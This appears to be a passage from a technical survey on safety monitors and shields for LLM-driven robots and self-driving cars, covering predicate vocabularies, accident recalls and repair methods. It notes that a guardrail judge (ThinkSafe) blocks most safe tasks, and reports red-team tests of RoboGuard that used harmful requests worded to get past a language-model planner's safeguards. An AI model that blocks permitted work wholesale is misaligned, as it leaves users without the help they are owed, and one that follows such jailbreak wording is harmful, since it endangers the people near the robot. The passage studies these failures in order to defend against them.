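In one rollout, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 40% of the time in the warning zone for heat. It never crossed the heat violation threshold, so a single predicate for "too close to heat" would have stayed false throughout. The monitor also recorded a brief violation of the clearance limit. The robot was in some warning or violation zone for 62% of the rollout, but an engineer who saw only the clearance violation would conclude that the main problem was one badly placed movement.

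The policies also did worst on heat hazards. The strongest of the four fully tested policies completed tasks safely in 35% of rollouts with heat hazards, compared with 47% when the hazard was a wrong order of actions. For the weakest, the figures were 12% and 27%. A vocabulary limited to collisions would therefore have left out the category where these robots most needed supervision. Lyu and colleagues did not test how many dangerous rollouts each category of monitor would catch on its own.

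### Fitting the vocabulary to the surroundings

A designer can't list every object a robot will meet, so Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, start from three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. Their system, RoboGuard, gives these rules to a language model, along with the robot's commands and a map of nearby places and objects. The model writes temporal-logic rules whose propositions each pair a command with an item on the map, such as goto(region_1). An automaton then checks the robot's plan and replaces the plan if it breaks a rule. The model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't easily use them to weaken the rules it writes.

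The tests of RoboGuard used requests for harmful acts, such as blocking an emergency exit, worded to get past the planner's own safeguards. With the most effective wording, RoboGuard reduced the share of successful attacks in simulation from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot could still do all the safe tasks.

The map limits what RoboGuard can forbid. In a test on a wheeled robot, a user asked the robot to find a person and run into them. No person was on the map, so RoboGuard had no rule to apply and let the robot explore. When the robot detected somebody, RoboGuard added a rule that kept the robot away from them. This works if the robot detects people from far enough away, but not if somebody steps out from behind a door.

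The language model can also fail to use a proposition that is available to it. Some scenarios depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon, and Ravichandran and colleagues name such subtleties as a source of missed rules. Their proof that the plan always satisfies the generated rules doesn't help if the relevant rule is missing. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the rules, successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The possible propositions stayed the same, so the increase came from worse rules rather than a coarser vocabulary.

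RoboGuard's propositions describe what the robot does, not what happens around it. The automaton restarts from its initial state each time it checks a plan. If the cup robot filled a cup with tea during an earlier plan, the automaton's state would no longer reflect that, so the map would have to record that the cup was hot.

### Writing predicates while the robot runs

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system that writes new predicates as small pieces of Python code. Before each action, a vision-language model looks at the scene, retrieves the three most similar examples from a memory, and writes tests for that action. One test might check whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. The program blocks the action if any test detects a danger.

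The program also reads the user's instruction and derives three kinds of timing rules. A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before switching it on. An obligation requires a follow-up action, such as turning off the stove, within a set number of steps. An adjacency rule requires the follow-up immediately. If the robot is about to break a rule, the program inserts the missing action into the robot's plan.

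The experiments compared this system with AgentSpec, which applies rules that people wrote in advance, and ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action directly. The table gives averages over three simulated household agents.

| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Safe plans for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% | 9% |
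| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 37% |

The generated predicates stopped far more dangerous tasks than the fixed rules, and the agents completed almost as many safe ones. ThinkSafe's low danger rate came mostly from blocking nearly everything. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the initial examples in RoboSafe's memory came from the same benchmark as the tests, and better fixed rules might have narrowed the difference. For long tasks, almost two thirds of plans remained unsafe or incomplete even with RoboSafe.

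RoboSafe adds a new predicate to the memory if its code runs without errors, even if the code tests the wrong thing. A check for "knife" that overlooks scissors would pass, and could then serve as an example for later predicates.

### Predicting danger from a fixed set of predicates

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates future risk using a fixed set of predicates taken from the safety rule. It describes each situation by the predicates' truth values and learns from recorded runs how often each combination of values leads to each of the others. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

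In household tasks, a monitor that stopped the agent whenever this probability fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. When the monitor warned the agent instead, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and 47.74% of tasks were completed. In simulated driving, a threshold of 30% raised false alarms on none of the safe journeys, 50% on three-quarters of them, and 70% on all of them.

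One of their examples shows how a coarse predicate can spoil a prediction. The rule says that a robot mustn't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the predicates are "stove on", "robot in kitchen" and "time limit reached". These have the same truth values after one minute away as after nine, so the monitor's risk estimate can't rise as the deadline approaches. For driving rules with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a countdown automaton, like the twenty-minute count for the cooling tea, which needs 203 states for a limit of 200 steps.

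Adding predicates makes the monitor slower and increases the data it needs. With stored results, each decision took 13 milliseconds for 8 combinations of truth values, 28 for 16 and just under 50 for 32. These delays are negligible for a household agent, but data are a bigger problem because each new combination needs its own examples. The statistical guarantee for household tasks requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, but the experiments used 30. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a vocabulary that is too coarse. If the cup robot's predicates don't distinguish tea from water, more data will only give a more precise average of the two risks.

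### Taking detail out of the vocabulary

None of these robot systems has been tested by removing predicates and counting the violations its monitor then misses. The closest experiment is on software agents, in *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor that checks the commands an agent runs, including their arguments, such as which file it is about to delete. Removing the arguments and keeping only the type of action reduced recall (the share of violations caught) by 31.9 percentage points and precision (the share of alarms that were correct) by 11.6 points.

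For a robot, this would be like replacing pour(tea, cup) and pour(water, cup) with a single proposition, "pouring". In a second ablation, the researchers kept the arguments but removed an intermediate step that helps translate written rules into checks, and recall fell by only 5.5 points. At least for this monitor, detail about objects mattered much more than the translation method. Most of the violations it missed without the arguments were ones that depended on them. The result may differ for robots, since an engineer can often guess the object from the place or the task.

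### Fixed lists and generated ones

A fixed set of predicates lets people check each one before the robot moves. The 81 confirmed violations are meaningful because every rule had a stable definition that a reviewer could compare with a video. If the predicates changed from one run to the next, an audit would cover only the runs it examined. Even fixed predicates are hard to review if a network computes them from images, because people can't easily tell what they measure.

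Using a fixed list of propositions limits coverage. *STeP* (2026), a system that writes temporal-logic specifications for robots, uses a fixed set of predicates and skills because the robot can evaluate and perform them reliably, but this keeps it from generalising to entirely new tasks. AgentSpec's results suggest that a fixed list can miss a lot when the danger depends on the scene.

Generated predicates can cover hazards that nobody listed, but they can also miss others. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language model that judged danger without any list of predicates. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. Someone reading a fixed list could notice that it has no predicate for valuables, whereas an engineer using a generated vocabulary has to find that gap by testing.

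Generated predicates are also hard to use in a shield that looks ahead, because the product of the automaton and the model has to be built before the robot acts. A new proposition can force the engineer to split the model's cells and solve the game again. RoboSafe's tests of the current scene avoid this work because they check only the next action. They could therefore let a robot enter the locked passage from the section on composition, where each step seems safe until the robot has no safe step left.

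For a robot that works near people, fixed predicates are the better basis for rules about known and serious hazards, such as scalds. Generated predicates are more useful as an additional check and as candidates for the fixed list. ManipVerse already combines the two. Some of its properties came from a language model, and the researchers verified them before any monitor used them. Until someone reviews a candidate, the robot could treat it as a temporary ban, which might block a few harmless actions but wouldn't weaken any existing rule.

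## Accident reports and repair after a missed danger

An accident can reveal a distinction that nobody thought to include in the vocabulary. The most detailed public records are about self-driving cars, because US regulators investigate crashes and publish recall reports. None of the vehicles below is known to use temporal-logic automata, but their software also sorts situations into categories and picks a response for each, so it can fail in similar ways.

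### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle would usually continue along its lane. Two features of this method mattered in the crash:

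- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
- When an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. An object of class "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
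|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so a goal for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks would not have helped by itself. The loss of her earlier positions mattered more. They showed that she was moving across the road, whatever her class, but the software dropped them from its prediction each time it reclassified her. An automaton that returned to its starting state whenever one proposition changed would have the same weakness.

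Once the software detected the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. It then slowed the car only gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

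Uber later changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so the result doesn't establish which were necessary.

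Uber could have found the missing goal without an accident. Its operator training included encounters with jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving.

### A collision with the wrong label

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

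After a collision, the software either pulled the car over or kept it where it was, depending on features such as who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly labelled this collision as lateral and responded by pulling over.

A correct label might have been enough to keep the car still, but the side of the impact is only indirect evidence about whether it is safe to move. A proposition such as person_under_car would describe the danger directly and also cover a person who ended up under the car after a real side impact. The recall report describes only the remedy's effect, that the updated car would have remained stationary, so Cruise may have added a category or just improved the labelling.

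### Smoke across an open road

A 2026 recall comes closer to adding a category. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. According to Quartz (2026), no traffic cones closed off the area. The car braked hard and stopped, and a Zoox employee reversed it remotely. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), it might not detect heavy smoke and respond to it. The missing distinction was therefore between a clear road and one that smoke had made unsafe to enter.

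TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the update added smoke detection, but in Al Jazeera's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls self-driving vehicles amid emergency response issues*, Zoox says the update enhanced an existing ability. If Zoox is right, the category already existed but didn't cover this smoke, and the repair was closer to changing a threshold than to adding a proposition.

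These cases show how a missing or wrong distinction can lead to harm, but not how often it does. Quartz reports that Zoox found no other event of this kind in its history. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

A single case also isn't enough to tell how many harmless actions the repaired software will block. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but it was then testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45. And accident reports are a biased sample, because a vocabulary that makes a robot stop too often rarely leads to an investigation.

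### Adding predicates when the model finds a path to danger

Engineers can automate the revision of a vocabulary with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the method behind the circuit checker of Clarke and colleagues. It compares an abstraction with a more detailed model of the same system, in four steps:

1. Build the abstraction from the current predicates and search it for a path to danger. If there is none, stop and report that the system is safe.
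2. If there is a path, replay it on the detailed model.
3. If the detailed model can follow the path, stop and report a real danger.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Add predicates that rule out the path, then return to the first step.

Suppose the cup robot's abstraction tracks whether the lid is on but not whether it is screwed down. The search finds a path in which the robot fills the cup, puts on the lid and reaches a person, and then the lid falls off. In the detailed model, the robot always screws the lid down and a screwed-down lid can't fall off, so this path is spurious. Adding the predicate screwed_down removes it, because the abstraction now records that the lid is secure before the robot sets off.

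A program can find such a predicate by working backwards from the danger. At each step of the path, it computes the weakest condition that guarantees the remaining steps won't end in danger. Just before the lid would fall off, that condition is "the lid is screwed down".

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a program that appends items to lists. An error occurs if an item marked as the last in its list has another item after it. The first search found a real error, because the starting condition allowed an item to carry two end markers and appending removed only one. After the researchers corrected the starting condition, the second search found a spurious path. Adding one backward condition as a predicate completed the proof for lists of any length.

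The method may never finish, since each new abstraction can contain another spurious path. König and colleagues' prototype could analyse only very small examples, mainly because deciding whether one condition implies another is hard.

A spurious path can have a cause other than a missing predicate. Some verification programs also round up the set of reachable states so that the computation finishes, and this can create spurious paths too. Yavuz's method first identifies which of the two caused the path. If it was the rounding, the program delays the rounding and leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

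### When the model finds no danger and somebody gets hurt

Refinement depends on the abstraction containing a path to danger:

| Path to danger in the abstraction? | The physical robot | Result of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| yes | can cause the harm | reports a real danger |
| yes | can't cause the harm | adds a predicate |
| no | can't cause the harm | correctly reports safety |
| no | causes the harm | wrongly reports safety |

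A missed danger belongs in the last row. The abstraction includes every move in the detailed model, so if the abstraction has no path to danger, the detailed model has none either. The method then has no path to replay and stops at its first step. The fault must lie in something the two models share, such as a label, the definition of danger or a move that both leave out. Evidence of the fault therefore has to come from outside the models, for instance from the injured person or a sensor the models don't use.

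People have to investigate after an accident. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for examining the decision program involved. An investigator starts from the logged values, changes one or more of them, and asks what the program would have done. The tool finds the answer by logical analysis of the program's code, so one question can cover a whole range of values.

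In their example, a self-driving car enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The investigator asks two questions:

- Could a different turn signal have made the self-driving car wait?
- Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling?

Answering "yes" and then "no" fits a reasonable driver, and answering "no" to both questions fits an impatient one. Answering "no" and then "yes" fits a car that was trying to cause a crash, because it waits for the other car to pull out in front of it. Judson and colleagues modelled their procedure on counterexample-guided refinement, but a person chooses the questions and decides when to stop. An investigator can use such questions to find out whether a logged proposition affected a decision, but can't use them to vary a fact that the program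 never reads, such as heat in a program that tracks only distance.

### Diagnosing a scald

Suppose the cup robot scalds somebody although its automaton never reached "violated". The engineer can test five explanations in order:

1. A sensor label was wrong. Correct the logged letters from video or other measurements, and run the automaton again. If it now rejects the trip, the label was to blame.
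2. A threshold was wrong. Recompute the letters with other thresholds, and check whether the automaton rejects the trip and similar ones.
3. A proposition was missing. Look for a harmless trip with the same corrected letters.
4. The temporal rule was wrong. If no harmless trip has the same letters, the vocabulary is fine enough and the rule needs to change.
5. The model was wrong. Replay the trip on the shield's model and look for a step that the model doesn't allow.

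The order of the tests matters because each relies on the earlier ones. An engineer who skipped the first test could add a proposition to make up for a broken sensor. The first two repairs also leave the alphabet and the automaton unchanged.

In this accident, the robot reheated a cup of tea. The robot has no thermometer, so a timer sets the proposition *cooled* to true twenty minutes after the last filling.

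| Step | What happened | Logged letter | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone in the kitchen, the robot fills an open cup with tea | {filled_hot} | {filled_hot} |
| 2 | The tea stands until it is lukewarm | {cooled} | {cooled} |
| 3 | The robot reheats it in the microwave | {cooled} | { } |
| 4 | It carries the open cup to a person on the sofa | {cooled, near_person} | {near_person} |
| 5 | The cup tips and scalds an arm | {cooled, near_person} | {near_person} |

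The first test finds a wrong label, because the timer kept `cooled` true after the microwave reheated the tea to scalding. But the automaton also accepts the corrected letters, because it moved to "not hot" at step 2 and only `filled_hot` can take it back to "hot". An engineer who stopped after this test would replace the timer with a thermometer and leave the hazard in place.

Labels can still be the whole problem in other accidents, possibly including Cruise's "lateral" collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how Zoox software could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right beside a car at low speed. In the cup robot, this would be like near_person turning false while the person was still there.

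The second test can mislead. Suppose cooled becomes true at 45 °C and the tea had cooled to 40 °C before the robot reheated it. With a threshold of 35 °C, the automaton would have stayed in "hot" and rejected the trip at step 4. But this lower threshold would also fail if the tea cooled to 20 °C before the robot reheated it. The engineer therefore has to vary the circumstances of the accident as well as the threshold.

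For the third test, the engineer finds a trip on which the robot poured away the lukewarm tea and carried the empty cup past somebody. This trip's letters are identical to the corrected letters of the accident, so no rule over the four propositions can separate the two trips. The engineer adds the proposition *heated*, which is true while something heats the contents of the cup. The microwave's switch can supply the value of *heated*.

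Waymo's recall of almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 may also have involved a missing category. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and that several cars drove into closed areas.

Adding heated changes nothing until the rule mentions it. The revised rule is:

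always ( (filled_hot or heated) → ( (near_person → lidded) weak-until cooled ) )

The automaton still has three states, but its alphabet doubles to 32 letters, so the product for the 400-position floor can have up to 38,400 states instead of 19,200.

Sometimes the system already has a category for the danger, and only its response is wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) described Waymo cars that slowed down when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads, but might not stop. Adding another proposition for floods would not have helped.

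The fifth test shows that, in the shield's model, tea can become hot only when the robot fills the cup. The model has no move that matches step 3, and without one the shield cannot predict the result of switching on the microwave.

### Replaying old trips and checking the shield

Before using the revised rule, the engineer runs its automaton on every recorded trip. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips, and the new automaton rejects the accident trip and five others that the old one accepted. The engineer watches those five. A trip was a near miss if the robot carried a scalding drink in an open cup beside people. If it carried something lukewarm, the new labels or rule may cause false alarms.

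The old letters are not enough for this replay, because they contain no value for heated. The engineer can reconstruct that value only if the robot stored video, appliance signals or other raw measurements. A log that contains only letters is useful only for rules that use the old propositions.

The engineer also has to recompute the shield and check that the robot can still do its job. The robot's metal lid can't go into the microwave, so the cup stands there uncovered. Somebody could walk up while the tea is scalding, and the robot couldn't cover the cup in time to avoid violating the revised rule. The new shield therefore never lets the robot start the microwave. The kettle doesn't have this problem, assuming the robot can put the lid on there before an approaching person comes within a metre.

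That shield is safe, but it stops the robot from ever reheating tea. If another rule requires the robot to start reheating within a minute of a request, no shield can satisfy both rules.

### Finding out why no shield exists

A synthesis tool that reports only "no shield exists" gives the engineer little help in fixing the problem. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of events that makes every possible controller violate the safety rule. Their program makes one copy of the rule for each time step, up to a chosen length, then uses a solver to check whether the environment has moves that lead to a violation whatever the system does. If not, it tries a longer sequence.

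An unconditional explanation of why rules are impossible to satisfy fixes the environment's moves in advance. In the microwave example, somebody asks for hot tea and then stands beside the machine, so the robot either ignores the request for too long or heats an uncovered cup beside a person. In a conditional explanation, the environment can respond to what the system does. Conditional explanations can be shorter but harder to follow, and some impossible rules have no unconditional explanation.

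Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. In an unconditional explanation, the modelled wind was too strong for any controller. A conditional one relied on wind that changed direction from one step to the next, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Engineers could address either by limiting the wind in the model, but would have to be sure the limit holds outdoors.

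The researchers tested two versions of eight industrial specifications. One method first replaced numerical comparisons with propositions, as in the Boolean abstraction described earlier, and the other worked on the numbers directly. For unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps, the searches took 8 to 14 seconds with propositions and 11 to 19 seconds with numbers. But preparation for the first method took another 3 to 7 seconds, so the total times were similar.

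Conditional explanations took much longer. With propositions, a search of up to 10 steps took between 6 and 89 minutes, and half of the specifications had no result at 20 steps. With numbers, 5 of the 16 cases had no result even at 10 steps. A robot that makes one decision per second takes 20 steps in 20 seconds, so this method may miss conflicts that develop slowly.

The explanation for the microwave suggests a change to the rule. A closed microwave door protects people from the tea, so the engineer could let lidded also be true while the cup is behind that door, without adding any letters. The robot could then reheat the tea, but it would have to keep the door closed until it had time to cover the cup before anyone came near.

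Another option is to keep the rule and give the robot a new skill, such as covering the cup with a microwave-safe lid. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (Pacheck, James and colleagues, 2021) automates this kind of repair. The program learns symbols from sensor data, including raw images, by recording what the robot's skills change. Roughly, each symbol stands for a range of values that a skill produces. If the data for two symbols are statistically indistinguishable, the program merges them.

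The user then writes a task in temporal logic over these symbols. If the robot can't guarantee the task, the program suggests new skills or changes to existing ones. One of its two methods tries out possible skills, and the other derives them during synthesis. The second method can't alter constraints the user has marked as "hard", so a rule against scalds could stay fixed during repair.

Pacheck and colleagues demonstrated the system on two physical robots, one that moved blocks and plates and one that handled vials, with tasks that the robot could not guarantee. At the time of the scald, the old specification already had a shield that enforced it, so a repair program of this kind would have had nothing to fix until the engineer revised the rule. The learned symbols might not have helped either, because they describe the effects of the robot's skills. The user would have to add a symbol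 for a person who walks up to the robot.

### Learning concepts from a robot's own failures

*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSYNC, a program that adds predicates after something goes wrong. Suppose a robot fails to pick up a hammer because the drawer is closed. ReSYNC first uses reinforcement learning to find a recovery skill, in this case pulling the drawer open. It then learns predicates that describe when the skill is needed and what it achieves, and adds them to the robot's planner. On later tasks, the robot can open the drawer before it tries to reach inside.

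A single failure can have several explanations. After the robot has opened the drawer and taken the hammer, the useful predicate could be "the drawer is open" or "the hammer is in an open drawer". ReSYNC distinguishes between them by simulating new situations, such as an open drawer with no hammer in it. It also uses the new skill with other objects, for example when the robot must put something into the drawer.

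With these variations, ReSYNC succeeded in 76% of new scenarios after the first stage of training in a simulated transport task with icy and muddy doorways. A version that learned only from the original recoveries, with the same number of recorded runs, succeeded in 44%. Across the four simulated domains, leaving out the variations reduced first-stage performance by 10% to 36%. ReSYNC averaged 70% on new combinations of objects and obstacles.

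A robot that learns only to recover has to fail first. In the transport task, such a method succeeded in 71% of scenarios like those in training but in none of the new ones. In another test, a physical arm inserted Lego blocks into a tower. ReSYNC could reposition a block before trying to insert it, while the recovery method waited until the insertion had failed and it was too late to fix. This difference matters even more for burns, because no later action can undo one.

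New skills can also make existing predicates less accurate. A robot that learns to push a block aside may nudge a drawer into a position that the robot's "open" classifier gets wrong. ReSYNC therefore retrains its existing classifiers before it looks for new predicates. Without this step, success on new block-stacking scenarios fell from 84% to 47%. An engineer who repairs the cup robot should retest near_person and lidded if the repair changes how the robot moves or holds the cup.

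ReSYNC assumes that the robot can detect a failure and identify the object responsible. It selects predicates with a planning score, so, as with the earlier programs, somebody would have to report a burn as a failed delivery. The training data would also have to include temperature.

### Fitting the vocabulary to the last accident

Several new propositions could separate the scald from the trip with the empty cup:

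| New proposition | Tea reheated in the microwave | Tea kept on a hot plate without a sensor | Tea that a guest pours from a flask |
|---|---|---|---|
| microwave_used | detected | missed | missed |
| heated, read from connected appliances | detected | missed | missed |
| is_hot, read from a thermometer | detected | detected | detected |

All three propositions would have prevented the accident, so it gives no reason to prefer one row to another. The engineer has to invent the cases in the other columns. The Zoox recall involves the same choice. A category for heavy smoke might not cover fog or dust, whereas "the car can't see far enough to stop" would. According to Al Jazeera, the US regulator has documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, which suggests that smoke was only part of the problem.

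A broad proposition like is_hot can be less reliable than a narrow one. The microwave's switch may be almost perfectly reliable, while steam could make a thermometer misread. If is_hot gives too many false alarms, somebody may add a delay like Uber's, which creates a new hazard. A robot could use is_hot as its main test and keep the microwave's signal as a backup.

With only one accident, a proposition can also look useful by chance. Suppose the engineer has 40 candidate predicates that have nothing to do with burns, and each is true on half of all trips. Each has a one-in-eight chance of separating the accident from three harmless trips with the same letters, so about five of the 40 would do so. With ten harmless trips, the expected number falls to 0.04. The engineer can therefore rule out most coincidences by collecting more harmless trips with the same letters as the accident, without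 waiting for a second burn.

Rare facts are harder to rule out. If guest_present is true on 1% of trips and happened to be true during the accident, it has about a 90% chance of being false on all ten harmless trips used for comparison, and so of separating them from the accident even if it is irrelevant. The engineer can copy ReSYNC's method and change one fact at a time, such as by reheating tea in a simulator with and without a guest. Cruise also searched its past driving data and ran extensive simulations of comparable collisions. That review took about three weeks because the circumstances were rare.

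Repairs can also leave propositions that the safety rule no longer needs. If is_hot is reliable, the engineer can switch to the simpler rule described earlier for a cup with a thermometer, and that rule doesn't use filled_hot, cooled or heated. The robot should still record them, because the next investigator may need them to find out whether the thermometer was wrong.
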